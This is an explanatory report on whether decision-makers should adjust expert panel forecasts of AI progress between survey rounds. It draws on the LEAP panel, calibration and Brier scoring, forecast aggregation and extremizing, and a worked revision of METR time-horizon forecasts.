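# When decision-makers should override expert panel forecasts of AI capabilities

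## How expert panels forecast AI and what counts as an override

Governments and other institutions that plan around artificial intelligence often use expert panels to estimate how fast it will advance. A panel is a fixed group of experts or skilled forecasters who each give a forecast, which the organisers combine into one number. In each round, the organisers send out questions, the members answer over a few weeks, and the organisers publish the combined numbers some time later. AI companies don't follow this schedule, so a striking result can appear the day after a round closes. An official who has just put the panel's number into a budget or a risk assessment then has to decide whether to keep using it. Officials override the panel when they change its number based on their own judgement.

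Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, asked its large panel on AI how well the best AI model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

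Dropping the 14% forecast took no judgement, since the question could no longer resolve below 33%. The 2030 forecast is harder to revise. It now sits at the lowest possible result, so it should presumably go up, but it is unclear by how much. According to a note beneath the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had collectively solved three. An official could read the same result as four years of progress in a few weeks or as two more programming problems solved.

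### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The panel in that case was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. LEAP sought experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, and 339 of them completed at least one of the first three rounds, which LEAP calls "waves": 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. LEAP publishes separate figures for each group, so the panel forecast that an official sees is usually the expert median.

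People who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from people who decline. Among LEAP's experts, 28% had ties to effective altruism (a movement about directing resources towards improving the world), compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues therefore weight the answers to match the invitation list, giving each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight. They found that the weighting did not substantially change the results.

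The panel's membership can also change between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered the second round. The median can move a little because different people responded, even if nobody changed their mind.

Rounds come about once a month and contain five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each round and the median superforecaster 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written reasons.

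Each LEAP round covers a different subject. The May and June 2026 round dealt with catastrophic risks. The next, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, dealt with disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction. An official waiting for the next round should therefore check which questions it will include. LEAP intends to repeat its recurring questions only about once a year and asks others just once, though it can quickly add a one-off question when a new model or policy dispute attracts attention.

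News here means evidence that became available after the panel gave its forecasts, but evidence can also arrive while the panel is still forecasting. In the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, members forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. On 8 May METR, the group behind the measure, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast as 3.4 hours. Members who answered in April could not have known about METR's result, but some who answered in the last three days may have. The published median combines both groups, so an official who adjusts it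 for the Mythos result risks counting the same evidence twice.

#### Medians and ranges

For a yes-or-no event, each panel member gives a probability. For a quantity, members typically give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, which are the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The headline figure is the median of the members' medians.

A panel's median forecast doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how unsure each one is. For the share of American working hours in 2030 that people will do with help from generative AI, the median expert said 18%. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, which measures disagreement between experts. The typical expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, which measures a single expert's uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues also pooled every expert's full range of belief into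 one distribution, whose middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. This pooled range is the one to use when judging whether news would surprise the panel, though half of all outcomes should still fall outside it.

#### How questions resolve

Each question has written criteria for settling the answer. The organisers prefer to use an outside data source. Where there is none, they plan to ask members, on the date in question, for their best estimate of the true value. Another method, not used in the first three rounds, scores members by comparing their answers with those of other members. Some questions are about the panel's own future opinion. In one, members estimate the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

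The criteria for a forecast are often narrower than the headline that seems to meet them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release for safety reasons. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the directive did not meet the criterion, and an official who raised the forecast to 100% in response would have misread the question. A smaller increase would have been easier to defend, since the directive showed that a government was prepared to intervene.

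### Calibration, the Brier score and log-odds

If a panel gives an event a 20% chance and the event happens, that alone doesn't show the panel was wrong, so its probabilities have to be judged over many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often such events happen, so that events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. The EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a calibration check on about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be no help in predicting which events will happen, since answering every question with the long-run average can produce perfect calibration.

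The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones, and LEAP uses it for yes-or-no questions. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose a panel says 20% and an official changes this to 40%. If the event happens, the panel scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and the official scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, so the override improves the score by 0.28. If the event does not happen, the scores are 0.04 and 0.16, so the override worsens the score by 0.12.

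The official's gains and losses from overriding the panel balance on average when the true chance is 30%, halfway between the panel's 20% and the official's 40%. If the true chance is above 30%, the official's forecast improves on the panel's even if 40% is wrong. If the news had raised the chance only from 20% to 25%, an official who went to 40% would have moved in the right direction but made the forecast worse.

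Log-odds are a better unit than percentage points for measuring the strength of news. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives −1.39 for 20%, −0.41 for 40% and 0 for 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, a piece of news adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the forecast starts. That amount is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the news if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't.

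Going from 20% to 40% adds 0.98 to the log-odds, which amounts to claiming that the news is about 2.7 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. This gives the official a specific claim to defend. News of the same strength would raise a forecast of 2% only to about 5%, and one of 50% to about 73%. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would raise the 40% to 64%, but three newspaper stories about the same benchmark result count as only one piece of evidence.

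### Changing the forecast, changing the policy and asking again

Officials can respond to news in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a ministry has a panel forecast of a 20% chance that some harmful use of AI will become practical within two years. A safeguard would cost 30 million and prevent a loss of 100 million. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying only if the chance is above 30%, so the ministry holds off. Then a company announces an impressive new model.

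The minister may decide that the chance is now 40% and buy the safeguard. This changes the forecast, and it is an override.

The minister may instead leave the forecast at 20% and buy the safeguard anyway, perhaps because the price has fallen to 15 million or because the announcement has prompted a second look at how bad the loss would be. This changes the policy without changing the forecast. The same is true if the minister simply wants to be careful, and the accurate record of that decision is "20%, and we are acting on it". If the minister wrote 40% instead, the next reader would take it for an estimate when it also reflected the minister's attitude to risk. Planning around the panel's 75th percentile instead of its median is also a choice about caution, because both numbers come from the panel.

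The minister may also ask for a new forecast, from the same panel or from somebody else. Getting one from a team of superforecasters has traditionally cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Asking again doesn't change the old forecast. If the decision cannot wait, the ministry still needs a number to use in the meantime, so it still has to decide whether to override the old one.

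A change to the panel's forecast, large or small, counts as an override only if the decision-maker makes it on their own judgement. A minister who believes the probability is 40% but settles on 30% out of respect for the panel's 20% has made a partial adjustment, which is still an override. A revision that follows a rule set in advance is not an override. Suppose the ministry had committed in writing to add 0.5 to the log-odds whenever a new model beat the panel's 75th-percentile forecast on a named test. When a model did so, the forecast would rise from 20% to 29% without anyone exercising judgement after the news arrived.

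Conditional forecasts make overrides harder to identify. LEAP's median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and $70 billion if it is rapid. An official who takes a new model as a sign of rapid progress, and so plans for $70 billion, leaves both forecasts unchanged and adds a view about which scenario is coming. That view overrides the panel's own probabilities for the scenarios if it gave any, and otherwise fills a gap.

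When it is unclear which of these has happened, it helps to ask which number the official would want to be scored on. An official who still quotes the panel's 20% but would want to be scored on 40% has overridden the panel without recording it.

### Three views of what to do between rounds

Supporters of deference think a decision-maker should use the panel's latest number unchanged until the panel reports again, because one person's reaction to news is likely to make a combined forecast worse. Supporters of revision argue that if the number leaves out important evidence, it is known to be out of date, and a decision-maker who has that evidence should adjust for it. Others want the forecast to change between rounds without relying on the decision-maker's judgement. They would leave the revision to a rule fixed in advance or to a faster source, such as a prediction market or the Forecasting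 Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which a group of AI models makes new forecasts of catastrophic risks every week.

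## The case for deferring to the panel until the next round

Supporters of deference can accept that the panel's forecast is imperfect and even a little out of date, as long as officials who adjust it in response to news would usually make it less accurate. Most of their evidence for that concerns aggregation (combining many forecasts into one, such as by taking the mean or median).

### Why the average forecast beats the average forecaster

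Suppose three panel members give an event a 10%, 20% and 60% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.537. The mean of their forecasts is 30%, and its squared error is only 0.49. The difference, 0.047, is the variance of the three forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. The same relation holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome:

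crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the forecasts

0.49 = 0.537 − 0.047

Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Each member's error is the difference between their forecast and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the outcome. Squaring that sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross terms cancel across the panel because the differences from the mean add up to zero. Since the variance of the forecasts can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever any two members disagree. This weaker result also holds for other measures of error. According to *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), the average answer beats a randomly chosen one, in expectation, on any strictly convex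 measure, roughly one that penalises big misses more than proportionately.

The panel member who said 60% did far better than the mean, with an error of 0.16 against 0.49. But the same person would have done worst of the three if the event had not happened, and nobody knew beforehand whether it would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to drawing any lesson about modesty from this identity. It is algebra, so it would hold even if the experts' body weights were used as forecasts of the oil price. He imagines students who have all missed an answer in the same direction and who lose marks equal to the square root of their error. A randomly chosen student's answer would then be expected to lose fewer marks than the class average. The students would still gain from discussing the problem, so the value of discussion can't come from the identity. He also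 argues that sticking to your own opinion doesn't make you a random member of the group.

Yudkowsky's point about random members matters more here than his point about scoring, which matters little because the Brier score uses squared errors. If an official were one more member, adding their 40% to a panel of 200 with a mean of 20% would move the mean to 20.1%. An official who uses 40% instead is letting one judgement outweigh 200. That could be reasonable if the official has seen something that none of the 200 had. Algebra can't settle whether it is, so someone arguing for deference needs evidence about how people actually forecast.

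### How much of a forecaster's error is noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasting error into three parts and illustrates them with a game in which forecasters predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Someone who knows nothing more should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss will say 0% or 50%, and these swings reflect information because they track the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias, a predictable error in one direction. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%, but these swings are noise because they have nothing to do with the outcome.

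They then applied this model to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast geopolitical events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. For forecasts made 30 days before a question resolved, removing all the noise would have cut an individual's Brier score by roughly half. Removing the bias would have cut it by about a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information. Even the superforecasters' advantage came more from low noise than from reading the news unusually well.

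Deferrers consider this the best evidence available, because an official who overrides the panel is a single forecaster, with a single forecaster's random error. Suppose the news warrants a rise from 20% to 25%, and the official's estimate is right on average but has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 percentage points. Keeping the panel's 20% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, compared with knowing the true chance. Overriding adds 0.10² = 0.01, four times as much. If the news warranted a rise of 15 points, keeping 20% would add 0.0225, and overriding would be better. For an unbiased official, then, a full override improves the expected score only if the warranted change is larger than the official's own typical error. Deferrers think most news about AI doesn't warrant changes that large, but this is an empirical claim and could be wrong.

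### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Page also gives a formula for the crowd's expected squared error, where n is the number of forecasters:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance

Variance measures how much each person's error scatters, and covariance measures how far different people's errors move together. If 100 forecasters have no bias and their errors are unrelated, each scattering by 20 percentage points (a variance of 0.04), the crowd's typical error is 2 points. If the covariance is instead 0.01, the typical error rises to about 10 points, and recruiting another 900 people would barely reduce it. Averaging also does nothing to reduce any bias they share.

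In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But both groups underestimated AI progress. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%. The aggregated forecasts were also no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

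The same tournament's forecasters erred in the opposite direction on green technology, predicting too much progress, so an official shouldn't always push a panel's technology forecasts upward. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Those who favour deferring can add that a standing bias in AI forecasts isn't new information. If a panel has a record of forecasting too low, its organisers can correct for that in every round, without waiting for an official to react to a headline.

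Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes a correction for errors that come from shared information. Each member gives a forecast and also guesses the average forecast of the others. Members with private information tend to expect their peers to be closer to the common view, so the gap between the two averages indicates whether that information favors a higher or lower forecast. The corrected forecast is three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess. If members say 30% on average and expect their peers to say 27%, the corrected forecast is 36%. This method beat the plain mean in all twelve experiments, though the tasks were ones such as calorie counts, coin flips and trivia. Members must answer the extra question during the round, so an official can't apply the correction afterwards.

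### How the methods of combining forecasts compare

A panel's number depends on how the organisers combine the answers. The forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60% can produce anything from 16% to 40%:

| Method | What the organisers do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by three | 30% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 20% |
| Mean of log-odds | Average the log-odds and convert back to a probability | 26% |
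| Weighting by track record | Give better past forecasters more weight, here double for the member who said 60% | 38% |
| Small elite crowd | Keep only the best past forecasters, here those who said 20% and 60% | 40% |
| Extremizing | Push the combined forecast away from 50%, here starting from the mean | 16% |

The choice of method can change the panel's forecast as much as many overrides would. Deferring to the panel is therefore easiest to defend when the organisers chose their method before the news arrived, because an official who picks a method afterwards is in effect picking the forecast.

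Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, used the Good Judgment data to work out which kind of error each aggregation method reduces. For untrained forecasters 30 days before resolution, the plain mean improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. The bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Near either limit, noise can move a forecast further towards 50% than away from it, so the mean ends up too close to 50%. Crowds of up to 75 people did only slightly better than small ones and had the same bias.

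Trimming extreme forecasts, or using the median, removes much of this pull towards 50%, but it can also discard knowledge. If the member who said 60% had instead said 95%, with good grounds, the median would still be 20%. Satopää and colleagues also point out that there is no principled way to choose how much to trim a single set of forecasts. The mean had a smaller error than the median in ten of the twelve experiments that Rilling compares. LEAP's headline figure is the median, which looks like a sensible choice but not a clearly superior one.

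Averaging log-odds avoids the problem at the ends of the scale because log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Satopää and colleagues tested a similar method, the probit average, which converts probabilities to an unbounded scale based on the normal distribution. It reduced noise and kept bias and information at roughly the same levels as among individual forecasters. They recommend it over the mean and the median when the main goal is to remove noise.

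Weighting panel members by their past accuracy can improve on a simple average. In *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, Budescu and Chen score each person by how much the crowd's accuracy changes when that person is left out, then give weight to the people who improved it. With 1,233 judges and 104 events, this beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They warn that equal weights may be safer when the questions used to measure skill differ from the questions that matter. This is a concern for AI panels, whose members may have built their records on questions resolving within a year and now have to forecast 2030. Giving more weight to recent forecasts also helps, but only if some members have updated since the latest news.

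Choosing good forecasters seems to improve accuracy more than refining the formula that combines their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared small crowds of superforecasters with ordinary crowds more than three times as large on 136 geopolitical questions. The superforecasters' Brier scores were 21% better. Even a plain average of forecasts from superforecasters in teams scored 15% better than the larger crowd's forecasts combined using the full algorithm, which included weights and extremizing.

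Whether this advantage extends to AI is less clear. The median question in those tournaments stayed open for 82 days, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters were less accurate than domain experts on AI benchmarks. An official who replaces LEAP's expert median with its superforecaster median because superforecasters have better records is relying on evidence from other subjects. The elite results support leaving a skilled group's average unadjusted. For superforecasters, Satopää and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the methods that need no past data, including plain averaging. They infer that most of the remaining disagreement among superforecasters was noise.

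Wide disagreement on a panel isn't always noise, however. In LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the median expert expected 33% accuracy by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%. The identity guarantees that the mean forecast has a smaller squared error than the members' forecasts do on average, but it can't show whether the optimists knew something the others didn't.

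### When extremizing helps

Extremizing is a response to the possibility that members know different things. A common formula is

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where p is the combined forecast and a is a number that sets the strength of the push. It multiplies the log-odds by a, so a = 1 changes nothing and anything larger moves the forecast away from 50%. With a = 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that justifies 70%. Someone with both clues should say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%, so extremizing the average could be right. If both forecasters had read the same report, 70% would be correct and extremizing would count the report twice. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue more generally that a weighted average isn't equivalent to a forecast based on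 all the forecasters' information, and they extend extremizing to forecasts of quantities.

The same formula turns 10% into 1.2%, which worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 if the event happens. The experts' forecast of 8.6% for the Olympiad gold medal was already too low, and the formula would have lowered it to 0.9%.

One problem is that the formula treats 50% as everyone's starting point. For a rare event, the starting point may be 5%. If two forecasters each move from 5% to 10% on separate clues, both have found evidence that the event is more likely, and somebody with both clues should say about 19%. The formula instead pushes the forecast below 10%. The more elaborate method that Satopää and colleagues tested pushes away from a starting forecast that the user specifies. They suggest collecting forecasters' actual starting points, which tournaments rarely do. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*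 (2016) instead uses the lopsidedness of the forecasts to detect a well-informed minority. In the three-person example, that would mean paying attention to the lone 60%.

In practice the adjustment is milder than a = 2. Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for teams of ordinary forecasters and 1.32 for elite teams, values fitted to earlier seasons. At 1.32, 70% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 5%. Satopää and colleagues also found that similar fitted adjustments could add noise at longer horizons, apparently because they fit chance patterns. Their longest horizon was 60 days, whereas AI panels often look four or more years ahead. At that range members probably have little private information to combine, so plain averaging is the safer default. An official who extremizes a published AI forecast after reading the news has even less justification, since the formula doesn't take the news into account.

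### The forecast as a check on the official

A second reason to defer to the panel would hold even if some officials were good forecasters. A ministry commissions an outside panel partly so that the people who want a policy don't also supply the estimate that justifies it. If the minister can raise 20% to 40% whenever a new model looks impressive, the panel's forecast will no longer keep the minister from buying a safeguard it didn't support.

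Officials acting in good faith can still bias a forecast through their choice of when to override the panel. Suppose that half of all news warrants raising a forecast by 5 points and half warrants lowering it by 5. An official who makes only the increases will hold a forecast that is 2.5 points too high on average. An auditor who examined each change separately would find nothing wrong, because each increase was correct.

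Overrides also make it harder to learn from mistakes. If only the final number is recorded, nobody can later tell whether the panel or the minister was wrong. Supporters of revision can reasonably reply that both numbers should be recorded and scored separately, as researchers can do with the US Federal Reserve's staff and policymakers. This solves the record-keeping problem but doesn't fully preserve the panel's role as a check on the minister, because a budget usually uses one number and readers will tend to assume it is the panel's.

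A published override might affect the next round. Budescu and Chen describe an experiment in which 144 people could revise their answers to factual questions after seeing what others had said. Their answers converged without becoming more accurate. Panel members who know that the minister now believes 40% may drift towards that number in the same way, and the official would then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Sending members the evidence is less risky than sending them the minister's number. Satopää and colleagues found that forecasters in the Good Judgment Project who could discuss questions in teams had more information and less noise than those who worked alone.

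### Keeping the forecast and changing the decision

The obvious complaint about deference is that some decisions can't wait. The deferrer's main reply is that an official can respond at once without touching the forecast, because a decision depends on costs as well as on a probability. Acting costs a known amount. Not acting costs, on average, the probability of the event times the loss that action would have avoided. Acting is therefore cheaper on average if

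probability > cost of acting / loss avoided

At a forecast of 20%, any measure that costs less than a fifth of the loss it avoids is worth taking. The ministry's 30 million safeguard against a 100 million loss fails this test. But if the ministry could avoid 30 million of the loss by spending 4 million on training staff and drafting contracts, that would be worthwhile at any forecast above about 13%. At 20%, the expected saving is 6 million before costs, so the ministry can start on the day the news arrives without overriding the panel's forecast.

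With this rule, officials can also skip some arguments about the forecast. If the safeguard is worth buying only when the probability of harm is at least 30%, a dispute over whether the news justifies 22% or 28% can't affect the purchase. For the news to raise the forecast from 20% to 30%, it would have to be about 1.7 times as likely if the harm is coming as if it isn't. An official can ask whether the news is plausibly that strong before working out an exact number.

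Deferrers sometimes overlook a limit to this reply. The preparations were already worth making at 20%, and the news only prompted somebody to look for them. Adopting the full safeguard purely because the harm now seems more likely would still override the panel, so a consistent deferrer has to wait until the panel reports again.

The cost of deferring depends on the length of the wait. Suppose the minister is right that the chance is now 40%, spread evenly over two years. Waiting one month before buying the safeguard then exposes the ministry to an expected loss of about 1.7 million. If the chance is still 20%, buying immediately wastes 10 million on average, because the ministry pays 30 million to avoid an expected loss of 20 million. The expected loss from a month's delay is therefore small compared with the waste it could prevent if the minister is wrong. But the wait for a recurring LEAP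 question can be about a year, and the expected loss over that time would be 20 million if the minister is right.

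## The case for revising the forecast when news arrives

Supporters of revision start from the fact that a forecast made in April can't reflect something that happened in May. They can accept everything that deferrers claim for aggregation, including that averaging 200 forecasts removes a great deal of noise. But no method of combining the forecasts can account for a result that none of the 200 members knew about.

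An official who keeps the forecast at 20% after a striking result is also making a judgement about the news, since this treats the result as equally likely whether or not the event is coming. That may be the best estimate, but supporters of revision think it needs an argument.

A panel's forecast needs revising when news arrives, even if the panel allowed for that news in advance. Suppose members think there is a one-in-four chance that some company will demonstrate a prototype before the next round. They would put the event they are forecasting at 40% after a demonstration and at about 13% without one, so today they say 20%, the weighted average. That forecast is right on average, but by the next round the right forecast will be either 40% or about 13%. An official who would go up to 40% after a demonstration should therefore go down to about 13% if the months pass without one.

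### What the panel would say if it knew

Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004) distinguishes two reasons for deferring to an expert. A database-expert has more information than you do, while an analyst-expert is better than you at judging what a given body of information implies. If a database-expert has all your information and more, you can simply adopt her probability. With an analyst-expert, you have to adopt the probability she would give if she also knew what you know.

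Suppose a patient sees a specialist on Monday and gets a blood test back on Tuesday. The specialist still understands the disease far better than the patient, but Monday's diagnosis didn't take the test into account. The patient should consider what the specialist would say after seeing the test, rather than relying on Monday's probability or working out a new one alone from a search engine.

When a forecasting round closes, the panel usually has better information and analysis than the official. Later news narrows the panel's advantage in information but not in analysis. So an official who overrides the forecast should try to predict what the panel would say if it knew the news, which is a more modest task than trying to outthink the panel.

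It also rules out some overrides that only look like responses to news. A minister who raises the forecast because he believes the panel has always been too cautious about AI is disputing its analysis, and he would need evidence from the accuracy of its past forecasts.

An official can sometimes predict what a panel would say about the news because the panel gave a conditional forecast and the news meets the condition. Members' written reasons can also help. If many of them gave a low number because of one obstacle, and the news is that a company has overcome it, the forecast should probably change a lot. But it should hardly change if they wrote that they expected the obstacle to be overcome this year.

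The LEAP panel's forecast of AI's long-term impact changed little over nine months. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. An official who assumed that nine months of AI news had moved the panel by a full level would have overestimated its reaction several times over. A forecast of next year's benchmark scores should move more, because a single result does much more to determine the answer.

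### How far to move

Predicting what the panel would say is uncertain, and those who favor deferring to the panel will argue that the noise in the official's prediction makes the attempt self-defeating. Whether they are right depends on three quantities.

Call the difference between the panel's published forecast and what it would say now the shift. Let D be the mean square of the shift, which is the average of its square over many comparable occasions. The official's estimate of the shift has a random error that changes from one occasion to the next, with variance N, and a bias B that is the same every time. The expected squared errors are then:

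- deferring: D
- full override: N + B²
- moving a fraction w of the way: (1 − w)²D + w²(N + B²)

An official who moves a fraction w leaves 1 − w of the shift uncorrected and takes on a fraction w of their own error. Squaring the total gives the two terms above, plus a cross term that averages zero under two assumptions: the shift averages zero, and the official's errors are independent of it. The expected error is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, that is, where (1 − w)D = w(N + B²). This gives

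best w = D / (D + N + B²)

Moving the forecast by a fraction w beats deferring to the panel when w is above zero and below twice its best value, because the condition (1 − w)²D + w²(N + B²) < D simplifies to w < 2D/(D + N + B²).

A full override means w = 1, so it beats deferring only if D is greater than N + B². This is the deferrers' test, that the warranted change must exceed the official's typical error, with bias added. Even when a full override fails this test, some small adjustment in the direction of the news has a lower expected error than none, as long as D is above zero. In the deferrers' example, where the news warranted a change of 5 percentage points and the official's typical error was 10, the best adjustment is a fifth of the change the official has in mind. Noise is therefore a reason to adjust less, unless officials can't be trusted to stop partway, in which case it can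 justify making no adjustment.

The numbers can be in any unit that suits the forecast, such as log-odds for a probability or doublings for a quantity that grows exponentially. Suppose an official's estimates of the shift have a typical random error of 0.8 doublings (N = 0.64) and overstate it by 0.3 doublings on average (B = 0.3), so N + B² = 0.73. The table gives the expected squared error for typical shifts of 1 doubling and 0.4 doublings.

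| What the official does | Typical shift of 1 doubling (D = 1) | Typical shift of 0.4 doublings (D = 0.16) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the panel's forecast | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Overrides in full | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Moves halfway | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Moves the best fraction | 0.42 (w = 0.58) | 0.13 (w = 0.18) |

When the typical shift is a whole doubling, a full override beats deferring, and moving halfway does almost as well as moving the best fraction. When the typical shift is 0.4 doublings, a full override is more than four times as bad as deferring, and moving more than 36% of the way is worse than not moving at all. The official is equally skilled in both columns, but the panel's forecast is further out of date when the typical shift is larger.

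The best w is also the share of the deferrer's expected squared error that the adjustment removes, which is 58% when D is 1 but only 18% when D is 0.16. So when the right adjustment is small, it also removes little of the error, and an official who would have to use political capital or staff time to make it could reasonably defer to the panel instead.

If the shifts in different months are independent, D grows in proportion to the time since the round, so a D of 0.16 after one month becomes 1 after a little more than six. The same official, with the same errors, should then mostly ignore their own estimate one month after the round but move more than halfway towards it seven months after the round. LEAP repeats its recurring questions only about once a year, so an official could face both situations with the same forecast.

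The formula's assumptions are more doubtful than its algebra. It assumes that shifts in the panel's forecast average zero, because a rational panel that expected its forecast to move in a known direction would already have moved it. Real panels may not be this rational, and AI forecasts have more often been too low than too high. An official who habitually exaggerates would then look skilled, because the exaggeration would offset the panel's caution. It is cleaner to correct the panel's forecast for any known bias first, then apply the formula.

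Independence fails if officials overreact to large news. Suppose the official's estimate is one and a half times the true shift, before any random error and bias. When D is 1, the best fraction then drops from 0.58 to 0.50. Officials can also discount too much. A careful official may have already reduced their first estimate to allow for their own unreliability, and multiplying that reduced estimate by 0.58 discounts the same uncertainty twice. An official using the formula should therefore start from the unadjusted estimate.

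An official has to estimate D, N and B, and evidence on all three comes later in this report. How quickly AI forecasts go out of date bears on D, the record of individuals and officials who changed forecasts bears on N, and policy preferences are one source of B.

### Revising a forecast of AI time horizons

When the Mythos result arrived during LEAP's spring 2026 round, an official could have calculated how much of the forecast increase had already happened. The longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the round opened, METR put Mythos at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase the experts had forecast by the end of the year had already occurred.

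Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. An official can keep that growth rate and reset only the starting point. From 3.1 hours on 8 May, with 7.8 months left in the year, the forecast becomes

3.1 × 2^(7.8/7.1) ≈ 6.6 hours

Deferring to the panel means keeping its forecast of 3.4 hours. The horizon would then grow by only 10% in the rest of 2026, a pace at which it would take almost five years to double. Probably few panel members would have defended that forecast on 9 May.

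The reset is a good example of applying Hall's question, because it changes what the panel didn't know and keeps what it had already judged. Faster growth rates were available in January, when METR (2026) estimated that 50% time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and about every 197 days over the whole record. Starting from the Mythos result, the faster rate gives about 11 hours by the end of the year. But panel members could have read the January estimate before they answered, and their median implies growth slightly slower than even the long-run trend. An official who adopts the 11-hour figure is responding to the news but also overruling the panel on the growth rate, which it had the chance to consider.

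#### How much the measurement can bear

The 3.1 hours is a rather indirect estimate, made using the method described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The estimate is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The set has few long tasks, so the curve for a very capable model rests on little data. When METR added Mythos to the page, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

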